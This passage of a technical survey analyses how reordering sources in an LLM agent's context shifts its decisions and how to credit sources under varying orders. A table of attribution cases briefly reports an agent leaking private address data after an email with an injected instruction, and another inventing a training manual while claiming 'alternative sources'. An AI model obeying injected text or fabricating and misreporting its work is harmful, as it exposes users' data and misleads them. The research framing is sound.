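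Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) shuffled the images that came with a question in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, an audit of models that accept text and images. They first excluded questions that referred to an image by its position, such as "the second picture". This removed 52 of 70 questions in one dataset but only 5 of 200 in another. Without this check, most of the "order effects" in the first dataset could have been correct answers to questions whose meaning had changed with the shuffle.

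### Choosing the orders

With $n$ sources there are $n!$ possible orders, so testing all of them is practical only for short lists.

| Design | Orders for 4 sources | Orders for 8 sources | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | 40,320 | Preference for a source, effect of position, effect of which source precedes which, and effects of particular sequences |
| Random orders | Any number | Any number | The same effects, but only approximately |
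| Reversal | 2 | 2 | Nothing beyond whether reversing the list matters |
| Rotations | 4 | 8 | Preference for a source from effect of position, if precedence has no effect |
| Balanced orders | 4 | 8 | Preference for a source from the average effects of position and precedence |

Reversing the sources requires testing only one new order, but it flips the relative order of every pair and moves every source except the middle one in an odd-numbered list. If the decision changes, the experimenter can't tell which of these changes caused it.

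Random orders can be unbalanced. With six different random orders of four sources, a given source has a 14% chance of never coming first. Testing only two orders also misses many cases where the order changes the answer. In the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, testing two orders identified between 47% and 80% of the text questions whose answers changed across six orders.

Rotations put each source in each position exactly once. For four sources, they are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Let A be the courier record of the loss and B the warehouse message that contradicts it. Suppose the agent always follows whichever of the two comes later. A comes before B in three of the four rotations, so the agent follows the warehouse message three times out of four. An experimenter might conclude that the agent trusts the warehouse more, although its choice depends only on the order.

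The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this mistake. Each source still appears in each position once, but it also comes immediately before every other source once. A comes before B in half of the orders. The agent now follows each report twice. Statisticians call this a Williams design. With an odd number of sources, it requires twice as many orders as there are sources.

Even these four orders can't distinguish an agent that follows the later report from one that follows the courier record whenever it is in the second half of the context. Comparing CDAB with CDBA can distinguish them, because the courier record is in the second half in both orders and only its position relative to the warehouse message changes. Swapping two neighbouring sources like this is often the clearest follow-up after a broader test has found an effect.

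### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Research on source order usually starts from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which moved the one passage that answered a question to different places in a long context. Models generally did best when the passage was near the beginning or the end. Later studies that shuffled several relevant sources found no single pattern that holds for all models, and much of the disagreement they report may not come from order.

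Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models with six random orders per question, and counted a question as changed if the six answers were not all the same. Averaged over the models, 26% of questions changed when retrieved documents were reordered, and 41% changed when shorter passages were reordered. The rate was 24% for images, 36% for answer options and 50% for mixtures of text and images. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average rate across the five kinds of test, at 13.4%.

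They also repeated the standard order six times, but only with two Gemini models and some of the datasets. These are the results for medical questions with passages and with images:

| Moved sources | Model | Same order | Different orders | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
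| Images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

For Flash, the noise floor is more than two-thirds of the rate with different orders, even though random sampling was switched off. The floor may also be too low, because it was measured only with the standard order, and the model might be less certain of its answer in other orders.

The other 16 models had no such control, but the 12 open ones ran locally without random sampling, which probably made them much more repeatable. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) reran identical requests on three local Qwen models in *What Counts as Evidence?*, and only 0.39% to 1.40% of the answers changed. Noise of that size would affect a few per cent of questions over six runs, which is too few to explain why moving passages changed the open models' answers to 34% to 72% of questions. Some of those changes may be differences in wording, because the audit compares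 short answers as text after tidying them up.

In the audit, reordering the descriptions of the available tools had no reliable effect when the request made it clear which tool to use.

### When the agent can stop early

Feng and colleagues gave nine models 1,050 diagnostic problems built from published case reports. Each case has about 26 findings, which the model receives one at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or submits one of ten diagnoses, which ends the case. Three other models marked the earliest point at which the findings single out the correct diagnosis, which was around the 21st finding on average. The researchers shuffled only the findings before that point, into up to four new orders per case.

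Reordering changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. An outcome counts as changed if the model submits different diagnoses in the two orders, or submits a diagnosis in only one of them. These rates are not adjusted for disagreement between identical repeats.

The relabelling test probably gives a rough upper limit on the noise, because its rates include both ordinary noise and any effect of the letters. The highest relabelling rate was 28.8%, just below the lowest reordering rate of 29.0%. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reordering effect in any model, but it could explain a good part of it.

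The models also often saw different evidence in the two orders before deciding. A model that submits a diagnosis after ten findings may have seen a different ten in each order. When a model waited in both orders until the evidence was sufficient, it had seen the same findings by that point, and the outcomes disagreed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases for eight of the models. (The ninth almost always submitted earlier, leaving only seven cases.) Cases where the model waited both times aren't a fair sample of all cases. Still, the lower rates suggest that much of the original effect came from which findings the model had seen when it stopped.

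At that point, the models also gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities in both orders. The remaining disagreement may therefore have more to do with whether and when the models submitted than with which diagnosis they rated most likely.

Feng and colleagues tested a possible remedy, and their results fit this explanation. They added software that allowed a diagnosis only after a separate check against all the findings so far. In five models, the share of diagnoses that changed after reordering fell from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%. The software also gave the models medical reference material, so the check may not account for the whole drop.

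### Event time against presentation order

Presentation order is easy to confuse with event time, which is when the events in the sources happened. Logs usually list events from oldest to newest, so an agent that follows the latest event will make the same decisions as one that follows the last paragraph.

Zhang and colleagues varied the two separately. In one of their scenarios, a trusted record says where a binder was at 10:00, and the model has to judge which of two places, A or B, the evidence supports for 14:00. The report in favour of B describes either 12:00 or 08:00, and it comes either before or after the report in favour of A. A report about 08:00 is older than the trusted record, so its age is a good reason to give it less weight, wherever it appears. The effects are

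$$\text{order effect} = P(\text{B} \mid \text{B first}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{A first})$$

$$\text{time effect} = P(\text{B} \mid \text{B at 12:00}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{B at 08:00})$$

They average the order effect over the two event times and the time effect over the two orders. A positive order effect means the model favours the report it reads first.

A separate test measured whether models follow reliable sources. Two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record. In separate requests, they asked which claim the evidence supported, then swapped the records and asked again.

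They tested 13 models, but the smallest gave too few valid answers to measure any effects. These are some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points:

| Model | Order effect | Time effect | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.8 | 32.2 | 87.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | 52.3 | 99.2% | 0.7 |
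| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 | 44.2 | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 39.4 | 17.0 | 75.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | 25.3 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | 68.2 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.0 | 87.0 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | 99.8 | 100.0% | 100.0 |

The difference between Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-6 Sol would barely show in an ordinary log, which runs from oldest to newest. Changing the report's time from 08:00 to 12:00 in such a log also moves the report from first to last, so the change in a model's choices is the time effect minus the order effect. That is 96.0 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 100.0 for GPT-6 Sol, so both models would seem to follow event time almost perfectly. In a log that runs from newest to oldest, the change is the sum of the two effects, which is only 8.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B but 99.6 for GPT-6 Sol.

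An average order effect can also hide variation within one model. GPT-5.4's effect was −1.7 points when the report favouring B described the earlier time and −26.0 points when it described the later one.

The last two columns show that a model can recognise a reliable source without following it. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better record, yet swapping the records never changed its choice, while GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. The study doesn't define a correct answer for this task, but it would be sensible to follow the better record, because a source that is right half the time when there are two possibilities is no better than a coin toss.

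Two of the models that largely ignored the records could use them. When Zhang and colleagues listed the facts about each source again and added a rule for weighing evidence, swapping the records had an effect of about 65 points in both Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. With the list but no rule, the effects were 25.2 and 17.8 points. In Qwen3.5-9B, the only other model in this experiment, the effect still never exceeded 0.6 points.

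The rule also included an instruction not to decide on textual order alone, but it made no clear difference to the order effect. Inserting irrelevant text before the question made a large difference. In the full set of 500 scenarios, it moved the order effect from −41.8 to −16.0 in Qwen3.5-27B, from −26.7 to −11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B and from 16.7 to 34.9 in Qwen3.5-9B. All three models shifted towards the earlier report, possibly because the later report loses an advantage when it is no longer right next to the question. An order effect measured with the sources directly before the question may therefore not hold for an agent whose software adds instructions in between.

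### When the sources contradict each other

In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models questions with two kinds of evidence: written passages and short facts from a knowledge graph. Either kind was enough to answer the question, but the researchers made one of them false and put the correct evidence before or after it.

The table shows how much better some of the models did when the correct evidence came first. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missing and wrong answers.

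| Model | When the graph facts were false | When the passages were false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | −0.3 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −4.8 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini | −0.7 | 0.2 |

The passages are correct in one column and the graph facts are correct in the other, so putting the correct evidence first means a different order in each. The results suggest that Open-Mistral-7B generally relies more on whichever source comes first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on whichever comes last. Qwen3-8B did much better with the passages first when they were correct, but order hardly mattered when they were false, so it fits neither pattern.

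Differences of a point or less may be noise, since they aren't corrected for how much scores vary when the same order is run again. The effect of order can also depend on the metric. When the graph facts were false, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score was 4.7 points lower with the correct evidence first, but its exact-match rate was 4.7 points higher.

The false evidence lowered every model's F1 score more than an unfavourable order did. Averaged over the two orders, false graph facts lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 64 points and GPT-5.1's by 43.

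### Selecting sources against reordering them

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) directly compares the effects of selection and order. An agent reads 50 short posts about remote work, five at a time, and reacts to each batch. It then recommends a policy, scored 0 for office-first, 1 for hybrid and 2 for remote-first.

To test selection, Usman gave the agent either 40 posts in favour of the office and 10 neutral ones, or 40 in favour of remote work and 10 neutral ones. To test order, he used the same 50 posts every time (20 for each side and 10 neutral) and put either the office posts or the remote posts last. He ran each condition 50 times.

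With Llama 3.2-3B as the agent, selecting office posts instead of remote posts lowered the average score by 0.68, because 34 of the 50 recommendations moved from remote-first to hybrid. Putting the office posts, rather than the remote posts, last lowered the score by 0.06, which was not significant (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

The order test had limited room to find an effect. In the selection experiment, a balanced set of posts already led Llama to recommend remote-first in all 50 runs, so reordering them could hardly have raised the score. Token probabilities might have shown a change in support that the recommendations did not. The other agent, Gemma 4-e4b, recommended hybrid in all 300 runs of both tests, so its results don't show how order would affect a model whose answer can change.

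Usman mainly wanted to find out whether a short test of selection can predict the effect of a long context. The agent sees five office posts or five matching remote posts and makes six related decisions about workplace policy. For each decision, the difference between the two average scores is the prediction for a different set of 45 posts. Usman developed the method with four model families and tested it on three others, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision with 20 pairs of runs each.

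The rank correlation between the short and long effects was 0.855. The average error of the predictions was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for predicting no effect. If an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction counts as large, the short test flagged 9 of the 13 combinations with a large effect in the long context and raised no false alarms. A positive result was therefore a reliable warning, but because the test missed four combinations, a negative result did not show that the agent was safe from one-sided selection.

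This evidence comes from a single synthetic domain, since Gemma 4-e4b wrote the 100 posts that Usman drew on and all six decisions concern the same subject. The five-post test also doesn't measure the effect of order, because it changes only which posts the agent sees.

### Why the results differ

The percentages in these studies measure different things. Paruchuri and colleagues count any change across six orders, Feng and colleagues compare pairs of orders, and Zhang and colleagues measure the net shift towards one answer. Claude Opus 4.7 has an order effect of only −2.3 points in Zhang and colleagues' study, but changes to its individual choices could have cancelled each other out.

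Models also differ in which position they favour. Qwen3.5-9B tends to follow the earlier report and Qwen3.5-27B the later one, so averaging their results would understate the effect of order on each. More capable models usually change their answers less often when the sources are reordered. In the audit of 18 models, the rank correlation between capability and the rate of changed answers was about −0.95, although the researchers estimated capability from the same trials.

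Order matters less when one source settles the question. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the state at 14:00, all but the two smallest models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so the large differences between these models in sensitivity to order and time nearly disappeared. Decisive evidence didn't have the same effect in the diagnosis study because the models also had to decide when to stop.

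The number of sources may matter too. Zhang and colleagues' order test uses two opposing reports, while Usman's agent reads 20 posts on each side, so moving any one post should matter little. No experiment here varies the number of sources while holding everything else fixed. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, but they reorder answer options rather than sources. They tested ten models that choose from a list of options in a single pass. For each question, they used as many orders as there were options and checked whether the model was correct in every one. Under this stricter standard, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151.

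That fall doesn't show that any one reordering is more harmful when the list is longer, because a longer list also requires the model to be correct in 151 orders instead of 4. If each order had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an error, the model would pass all 4 orders 98% of the time and all 151 only 47% of the time. Comparing pairs of orders would avoid this problem, because each comparison would use the same number of runs regardless of the list's length.

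An order effect that is small at each step can become large over a long task. Liu, Go and colleagues report pairwise comparisons for tasks where a model navigates a website by choosing one action at a time. By the tenth step, changing the order of the options led to a different path more than half of the time in nine of the ten models, and 46.6% of the time in the other.

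## Crediting sources when their order can vary

The formulas for dividing credit use a single score, $v(S)$, for each set of sources. But an agent reads the sources in sequence, and the same set can score differently in different orders. An experimenter who writes $v(\{X,Y\})$ has already picked an order for X and Y, often without saying so.

The sequences in an ordinary Shapley value only determine which sets of sources to compare. They don't change the order of the sources in the prompt, so they don't solve this problem.

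Removing a source also changes the order. Deleting the first of two reports moves the second to the top, so the measured effect combines the effect of losing one report with the effect of moving the other. Replacing the deleted report with a blank of equal length preserves the distances between tokens, but the remaining report is still the first the agent reads.

### Two reports that contradict each other

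In another invented refund case, X is a courier record that lists the parcel as lost, and Y is a driver's log that lists it as delivered. The probability of approval depends on which reports are present and which comes first:

| Context | Neither | X | Y | X then Y | Y then X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This agent gives more weight to whichever report it reads first. When X comes first, the leave-one-out effects are 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 for X and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for Y. When Y comes first, they are +0.1 for X and −0.4 for Y. So the courier record is the more influential source in one order and the driver's log in the other. Both results are correct for their own order, but an auditor who tested only one order would not know that the other gives a different result.

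### Two Shapley values for ordered groups

Game theorists have studied groups whose worth depends on the order in which their members join. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of several universities that invite a foreign expert, where the travel budget depends on the route. Two extensions of the Shapley value cover such cases, one from *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) and the other from *On values for generalized characteristic functions* (Sanchez and Bergantiños, 1997).

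In the Nowak–Radzik value, every source joins at the end of the list. If $\pi$ is an order of all $n$ sources and $\pi_{<i}$ is the list of those before source $i$, in that order, then

$$\phi_i^{\text{NR}} = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(\pi_{<i},\, i) - v(\pi_{<i})\bigr]$$

X adds 0.2 to an empty context and 0.1 after Y, so its value is the average, +0.15. Y adds −0.3 to an empty context and −0.1 after X, so its value is −0.20.

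The Sánchez–Bergantiños value averages the orders before it compares any sets. Each set gets the mean score over all the orders $\sigma$ of its members,

$$\bar v(S) = \frac{1}{|S|!}\sum_{\sigma} v(\sigma)$$

and the ordinary Shapley formula then uses $\bar v$ in place of $v$. Here $\bar v(\{X,Y\})$ is the average of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.45. X adds 0.2 to an empty context and 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 to Y, so its value is +0.225. The value of Y is −0.275. Both methods divide the same total, since 0.15 − 0.20 and 0.225 − 0.275 both equal −0.05, the average score with both reports minus the score with neither.

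The two rules can still rank the sources differently. In an example by Michalak and colleagues, player 1 is worth 1 alone and player 2 is worth 2. Together they are worth 3 if player 1 joins first and 8 if player 2 does. The Nowak–Radzik rule gives player 1 a value of 3.5 and player 2 a value of 2, while the other rule gives them 2.25 and 3.25. Player 1 ranks higher under the Nowak–Radzik rule because it gets all the credit for the increase from 2 to 8 when it joins second.

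The two rules differ in how they relate the order in which sources join to the order in which the agent reads them. In the Nowak–Radzik value, the two orders are the same, as in a log where new entries always go at the bottom. In the Sánchez–Bergantiños value, they are independent, so a source that joins late can still appear at the top of the prompt. When there are too many orders to test, the experimenter can estimate the Nowak–Radzik value by drawing a random order, adding the sources in that order and recording each change in the score. For the Sánchez–Bergantiños value, the experimenter also draws a second random order to arrange whichever sources are present.

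Because of this difference, the Nowak–Radzik value can miss a source that works by changing how the agent reads later ones. Suppose Z is the notice "treat every report below this line as unverified". It has no effect alone or after the courier record, but when it comes before the record, approval stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.7. Z never changes the score when it is added, so its Nowak–Radzik value is zero, and X gets +0.10. The Sánchez–Bergantiños values are −0.05 for Z and +0.15 for X. The zero follows from the null player property, which *Consistency to the values for games in generalized characteristic function form* lists among the conditions Nowak and Radzik used to characterise their value. This is a serious drawback because warnings and instructions in an agent's context often work like Z.

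The Sánchez–Bergantiños value also satisfies *balanced contributions*, meaning that adding Y changes X's credit by as much as adding X changes Y's. Alone, X gets 0.2 and Y gets −0.3. Adding the other source raises each Sánchez–Bergantiños value by 0.025, but it changes the Nowak–Radzik values by −0.05 for X and +0.10 for Y.

A simpler way to calculate the Sánchez–Bergantiños value is to fix one presentation order, calculate the ordinary Shapley values, repeat this for every order and average the results. A source's Nowak–Radzik value is likewise the average of what it adds when it joins at the end.

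| Measure | Order in the prompt | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | X then Y | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Leave-one-out effect | Y then X | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | X then Y | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | Y then X | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Sánchez–Bergantiños value | Both | +0.225 | −0.275 |
| Added when joining at the end | X then Y | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Added when joining at the end | Y then X | +0.10 | −0.30 |
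| Nowak–Radzik value | Both | +0.15 | −0.20 |

If the sources can appear in any order, an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as sources are added. Four sources have 16 subsets but 65 ordered lists, counting the empty one, and eight have 256 subsets but 109,601 ordered lists.

### When only some orders are possible

Constraints such as keeping a tool's result after its call reduce the number of possible orders. Eight messages that form four call-result pairs can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Only 2,520 of these orders put every call before its result, and only 24 also keep each pair together. Treating each pair as one source is usually easiest.

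*Asymmetric Shapley Values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), provides a way to divide credit under such constraints. They developed it for the input features of machine-learning models, some of which cause others. Each sequence $\pi$ gets a weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights sum to 1:

$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\bigr]$$

Here $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of sources that join before $i$. Weighting all sequences equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. To respect a constraint, the experimenter gives zero weight to the sequences that violate it.

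Suppose the agent reads courier record A and then writes note D, "parcel confirmed lost". The probability of approval is 0.1 with neither source and 0.7 with either or both. The ordinary Shapley value is 0.3 for each. But the note can't exist before the record, so the only permitted order is A then D, which gives the record 0.6 and the note 0. This result is appropriate for asking where the support came from, but it would mislead someone deciding what to delete from the final context, because deleting the record alone would leave the probability at 0.7.

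The calculation does not use the score of a context that holds the note without the record. This is an advantage over the ordinary Shapley value, which includes that odd context in its average.

However, the constraint can also affect how credit is divided between the sources it orders and the other sources. For example, the warehouse message B can join at any point, so adding it gives three permitted sequences: A, D, B; A, B, D; and B, A, D. If any one of the three sources is enough to raise the probability to 0.7, the first source in each sequence gets all the credit for that sequence. A comes first in two sequences and B in one, so A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2. The two reports have the same effect on the probability, but A gets twice as much credit because the agent wrote a note about it. This is possible because Frye, Rowat and Feige deliberately drop the condition that sources with the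 same role get the same value.

Asymmetric values restrict when each source can join, but they still use one score per set, so they don't allow for an agent that reacts differently to the same sources in another order. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* proposes a value for games where the order is restricted and also affects the score. An experimenter can use either of the earlier formulas for ordered groups and average over only the permitted orders.

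### Following the one order that occurred

If only a single order is possible, there is nothing to average. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score an agent's run in this way. They split the record into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each of which is one observation or one step by the agent, and reveal them to the model one at a time. After each component, they calculate the log-probability of the final action $a$ and its change from the previous value:

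$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

The prefix gain $g_i$ is what component $i$ adds when it is appended to the actual record so far. Averaging these gains over all orders would give the Nowak–Radzik value, with log-probability as the score.

Prefix gains sum to the total change in support after the first component, and computing them never requires moving or deleting anything in the middle of the record. The last component's gain equals its leave-one-out effect because nothing comes after it.

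For earlier sources, the prefix gain and the leave-one-out effect can differ widely. If two sources repeat each other, the first gets all the gain, even though deleting it would have no effect. If two sources matter only together, the last gets the gain. In the refund case with X first, X has a prefix gain of +0.2 on the probability scale but a leave-one-out effect of +0.4. Prefix gains are therefore better for finding when support for an action appeared than for predicting what would happen without a source.

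Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same model to calculate the scores. They designed seven of the cases and took the question about Belarus from an existing benchmark.

| What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Recommended a $1,000 chair despite a preference for frugality | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
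| Moved a delivery from the front door to the garage | The agent's memory retrieval after the user reported a rainstorm |
| Recommended gentle exercise to a user with an injured knee | The agent's own earlier reply about the injury |
| Leaked private address data | An email with an injected instruction |
| Correctly answered two questions about a document | The user's request |
| Wrongly answered "Belarus" to a research question | The first web search results |
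| Made up a training manual after its searches failed | The user's request, which described the missing report |
| Correctly calculated a total cost | The procurement file |

These results are all plausible, and the cases of an injected instruction and a made-up manual show how useful such a trace can be. In the manual case, the agent claimed to have used "alternative sources", but the user's own description of the report scored highest.

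It's hard to say how accurate the component scores are. Qian and colleagues describe them only qualitatively and don't remove the top component to see whether the agent would act differently. The user's request ranks first in two cases, but the formula defines a gain only from the second component onwards, so scoring a request that opens the record requires a baseline that the paper doesn't state. The Belarus case also shows how a prefix gain can favour early material. The first search results included the label "BELARUSIAN", and they would get most of the credit for introducing the word even if later results repeated it.

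The scores in the knee case may reflect wording rather than evidence. The user reported the injury in a message, but the agent's reply to that message scored higher. If the reply already recommends gentle exercise, a similar final text is probably more likely, whatever led the agent to recommend it.

After finding the top components, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside them. For a sentence $s$ in component $i$, with $P$ as the record up to and including that component, they add two quantities:

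$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid P) - \log p(a \mid P \setminus s), \qquad \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid P)$$

Drop is a test of necessity and Hold is a test of sufficiency. When they are added, $\log p(a \mid P)$ cancels out, and the score becomes

$$\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid P \setminus s)$$

It thus compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. A sentence can get a high score because it is sufficient, necessary, or a bit of both, and the total doesn't show which.

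Five people marked the sentences that most likely contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these in 93.75% of components, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out and for ContextCite. These percentages suggest there were 16 components, which would make the difference two components. The labels are human judgements of what probably mattered, and the test covers only the sentence stage. Prefix scoring alone did much worse on the larger A3Bench.

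### Averaging over the permitted orders

When several orders are equally acceptable, averaging the model's probabilities over them removes the dependence on an arbitrary choice of order. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) work out how much this improves predictions as measured by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct outcome.

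Suppose approving the refund was correct. The agent gave approval a probability of 0.6 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The log losses are 0.511 and 1.204, which average 0.857. The averaged probability of 0.45 has a log loss of 0.799. The difference of 0.059 is the *order-averaging gain*. If refusing was correct, the gain is 0.039.

The general result concerns a reference distribution $b$ that depends on the evidence but not on its order. If $q^g$ is the model's prediction in order $g$ and $\bar q$ is the average prediction, then

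$$\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g)\bigr] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim b}\bigl[\log \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \log q^g(y)\bigr] \ge 0$$

The KL divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when outcomes follow $b$. $J$ can't be negative because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. So the averaged prediction's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of the single orders, although it can be higher than that of the best order. In the example, the order with X first had a log loss of 0.511, compared with 0.799 for the averaged prediction.

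This affects credit as well as prediction. An experimenter who uses log-probability as the score could average the logarithms, which gives −0.857 for the context with both reports, or take the logarithm of the average, which gives −0.799. The Sánchez–Bergantiños formula averages the scores, so it uses −0.857. Either choice is defensible, but the two produce credits that can't be compared with each other.

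The gains that Chlon and colleagues measured are mostly small:

| Task | Model | Orders that vary | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen2.5-7B | 8 worked examples | 0.0023 |
| School maths, as multiple choice | Not named with the result | Worked examples | 0.048 |
| Questions with evidence | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 to 60 passages | 0.104 per token |
| Questions with evidence | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 to 60 passages | 0.0098 per token |

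A reduction of 0.104 makes correct tokens about 11% more likely, on a geometric average, than they are in a single order. On MMLU, the corresponding increase is 0.2%. Averaging over 16 orders on MMLU made no clear difference to accuracy, which was about 70% either way. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order tested, so order had little to do with most of the errors. The evidence tasks are the closest to an agent's context, and the tenfold difference between two models of similar size suggests that an experimenter can't assume that one model's figure applies to another.

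Averaging over orders is only appropriate when reordering leaves the task unchanged. Chlon and colleagues illustrate this by restarting the numbering of token positions in each worked example, so that the model had no information about which example came first. In a task where order didn't matter, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21 and the log loss rose by only 0.02. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the log loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66. A chronological record or a chain of reasoning resembles the second task, so averaging over its orders would mix the real evidence with versions that mean something else.

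A cheaper option is to shuffle the sources each time instead of averaging over many orders. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, do this in a method for paying publishers whose pages contribute to an AI-generated search answer. A language model divides the answer into $n$ key points and rates how well source $i$ supports key point $j$, as a number $v_{ij}$. The worth of a set of sources is then

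$$U(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of key point $j$. If two sources support a single key point at 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger one keeps the remaining 0.3, so their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3.

Once the sources have ratings, each set of sources has one worth, whatever their order. But order can still affect the ratings. Patel and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 3.5 on 30 questions that each had two relevant sources. They compared the two highest-ranked sources with the two relevant ones using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources in both groups divided by the number in either. The index was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. An increase of that size is equivalent to five or six of the 30 questions going from one relevant source in the top two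 to both.

They therefore shuffle the sources before each call to the model. This prevents any publisher from gaining a steady advantage from its position, which matters if money depends on the result. Order can still affect any single rating, so the credits for one answer may be off. The shuffling also happens after the system has written its answer. The credits measure how well each source supports that finished text, so they would not reveal whether the answer itself depended on the order of the search results.

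### Reporting an average that no run produces

One objection to averaging is that the average may not match any actual run. In the refund case, the agent approves with probability 0.6 or 0.3, depending on the order, but never with the average probability of 0.45. If the shop's software always puts the courier record first, the other order is irrelevant to a customer who wants to know why the agent refused her refund.

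The objection is right about explaining a single decision, which requires using the order the agent actually saw. The average measures how much the source matters when its place is arbitrary. The experimenter should report both numbers, together with the spread, so that readers can see how much the source's influence depends on its position. For the courier record, the experimenter could write: "In the deployed order, removing the record lowers the probability of approval by 0.40. Across both orders, the effect averages 0.25 and ranges from 0.10 to 0.40."

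With many sources, the range becomes less useful because it tends to widen as the experimenter tests more orders. A standard deviation doesn't have this problem. Part of any spread is sampling noise. In the refund case, the Shapley values of X in the two orders differ by 0.15. The scores for X alone, Y alone and neither appear in both calculations and cancel out of this difference, so only the two full contexts contribute to its standard error, which is about 0.034 with 100 runs of each.

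Sometimes the order varies in deployment, for instance when an agent calls two tools at once and lists the results as they arrive. The average should then weight each order by how often it occurs. If the courier record comes first in 90% of cases, the weighted average of the fixed-order Shapley values is +0.285 for X and −0.215 for Y. X then has the larger effect, whereas Y does when the orders are weighted equally. An experimenter who doesn't know the real frequencies should at least check whether plausible ones would change the ranking.

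### The order in which a memory was built

All these calculations start with the sources in the agent's context. But an agent with limited memory may already have discarded some records, and which ones it discarded can depend on the order in which it processed them. Discarded records get no credit in any presentation order because they are no longer in the context.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, test for this by building the memory twice from the same records, once in the original order and once in reverse, without changing the records' text or dates. In one example, a user has four conversation records, and the question is about the experience of making a budget. The memory groups all four as similar and keeps only the last to arrive. The original order leaves a record of later financial activities, while the reverse order leaves the one about enjoying making the budget,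 which is the only record that answers the question.

The main test covers 63 questions about 29 users, each with four to seven records. Xu and colleagues chose questions whose correct answer should not depend on the order of the records. They tested one memory that keeps the last record from each group of similar records, and another that keeps the three most recent records. The Jaccard overlap between the sources available in the two orders was 0.057 for the grouping memory and 0.166 for the recent-records memory. Answers from different orders also disagreed more often than repeated answers from the same order, by 53 percentage points for the grouping memory and 49 for the recent-records memory.

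The small overlap is partly built in. If a user has six or seven records and the memory keeps the last three it processed, reversing the order necessarily leaves it with three different ones. Whether the lost records mattered is a separate question, and Xu and colleagues answered it by putting them back. They selected cases in which one order had lost exactly one supporting record, then compared contexts with the same number of sources and the same length:

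| Memory | Supporting record present | Record lost | Record restored | Different record added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
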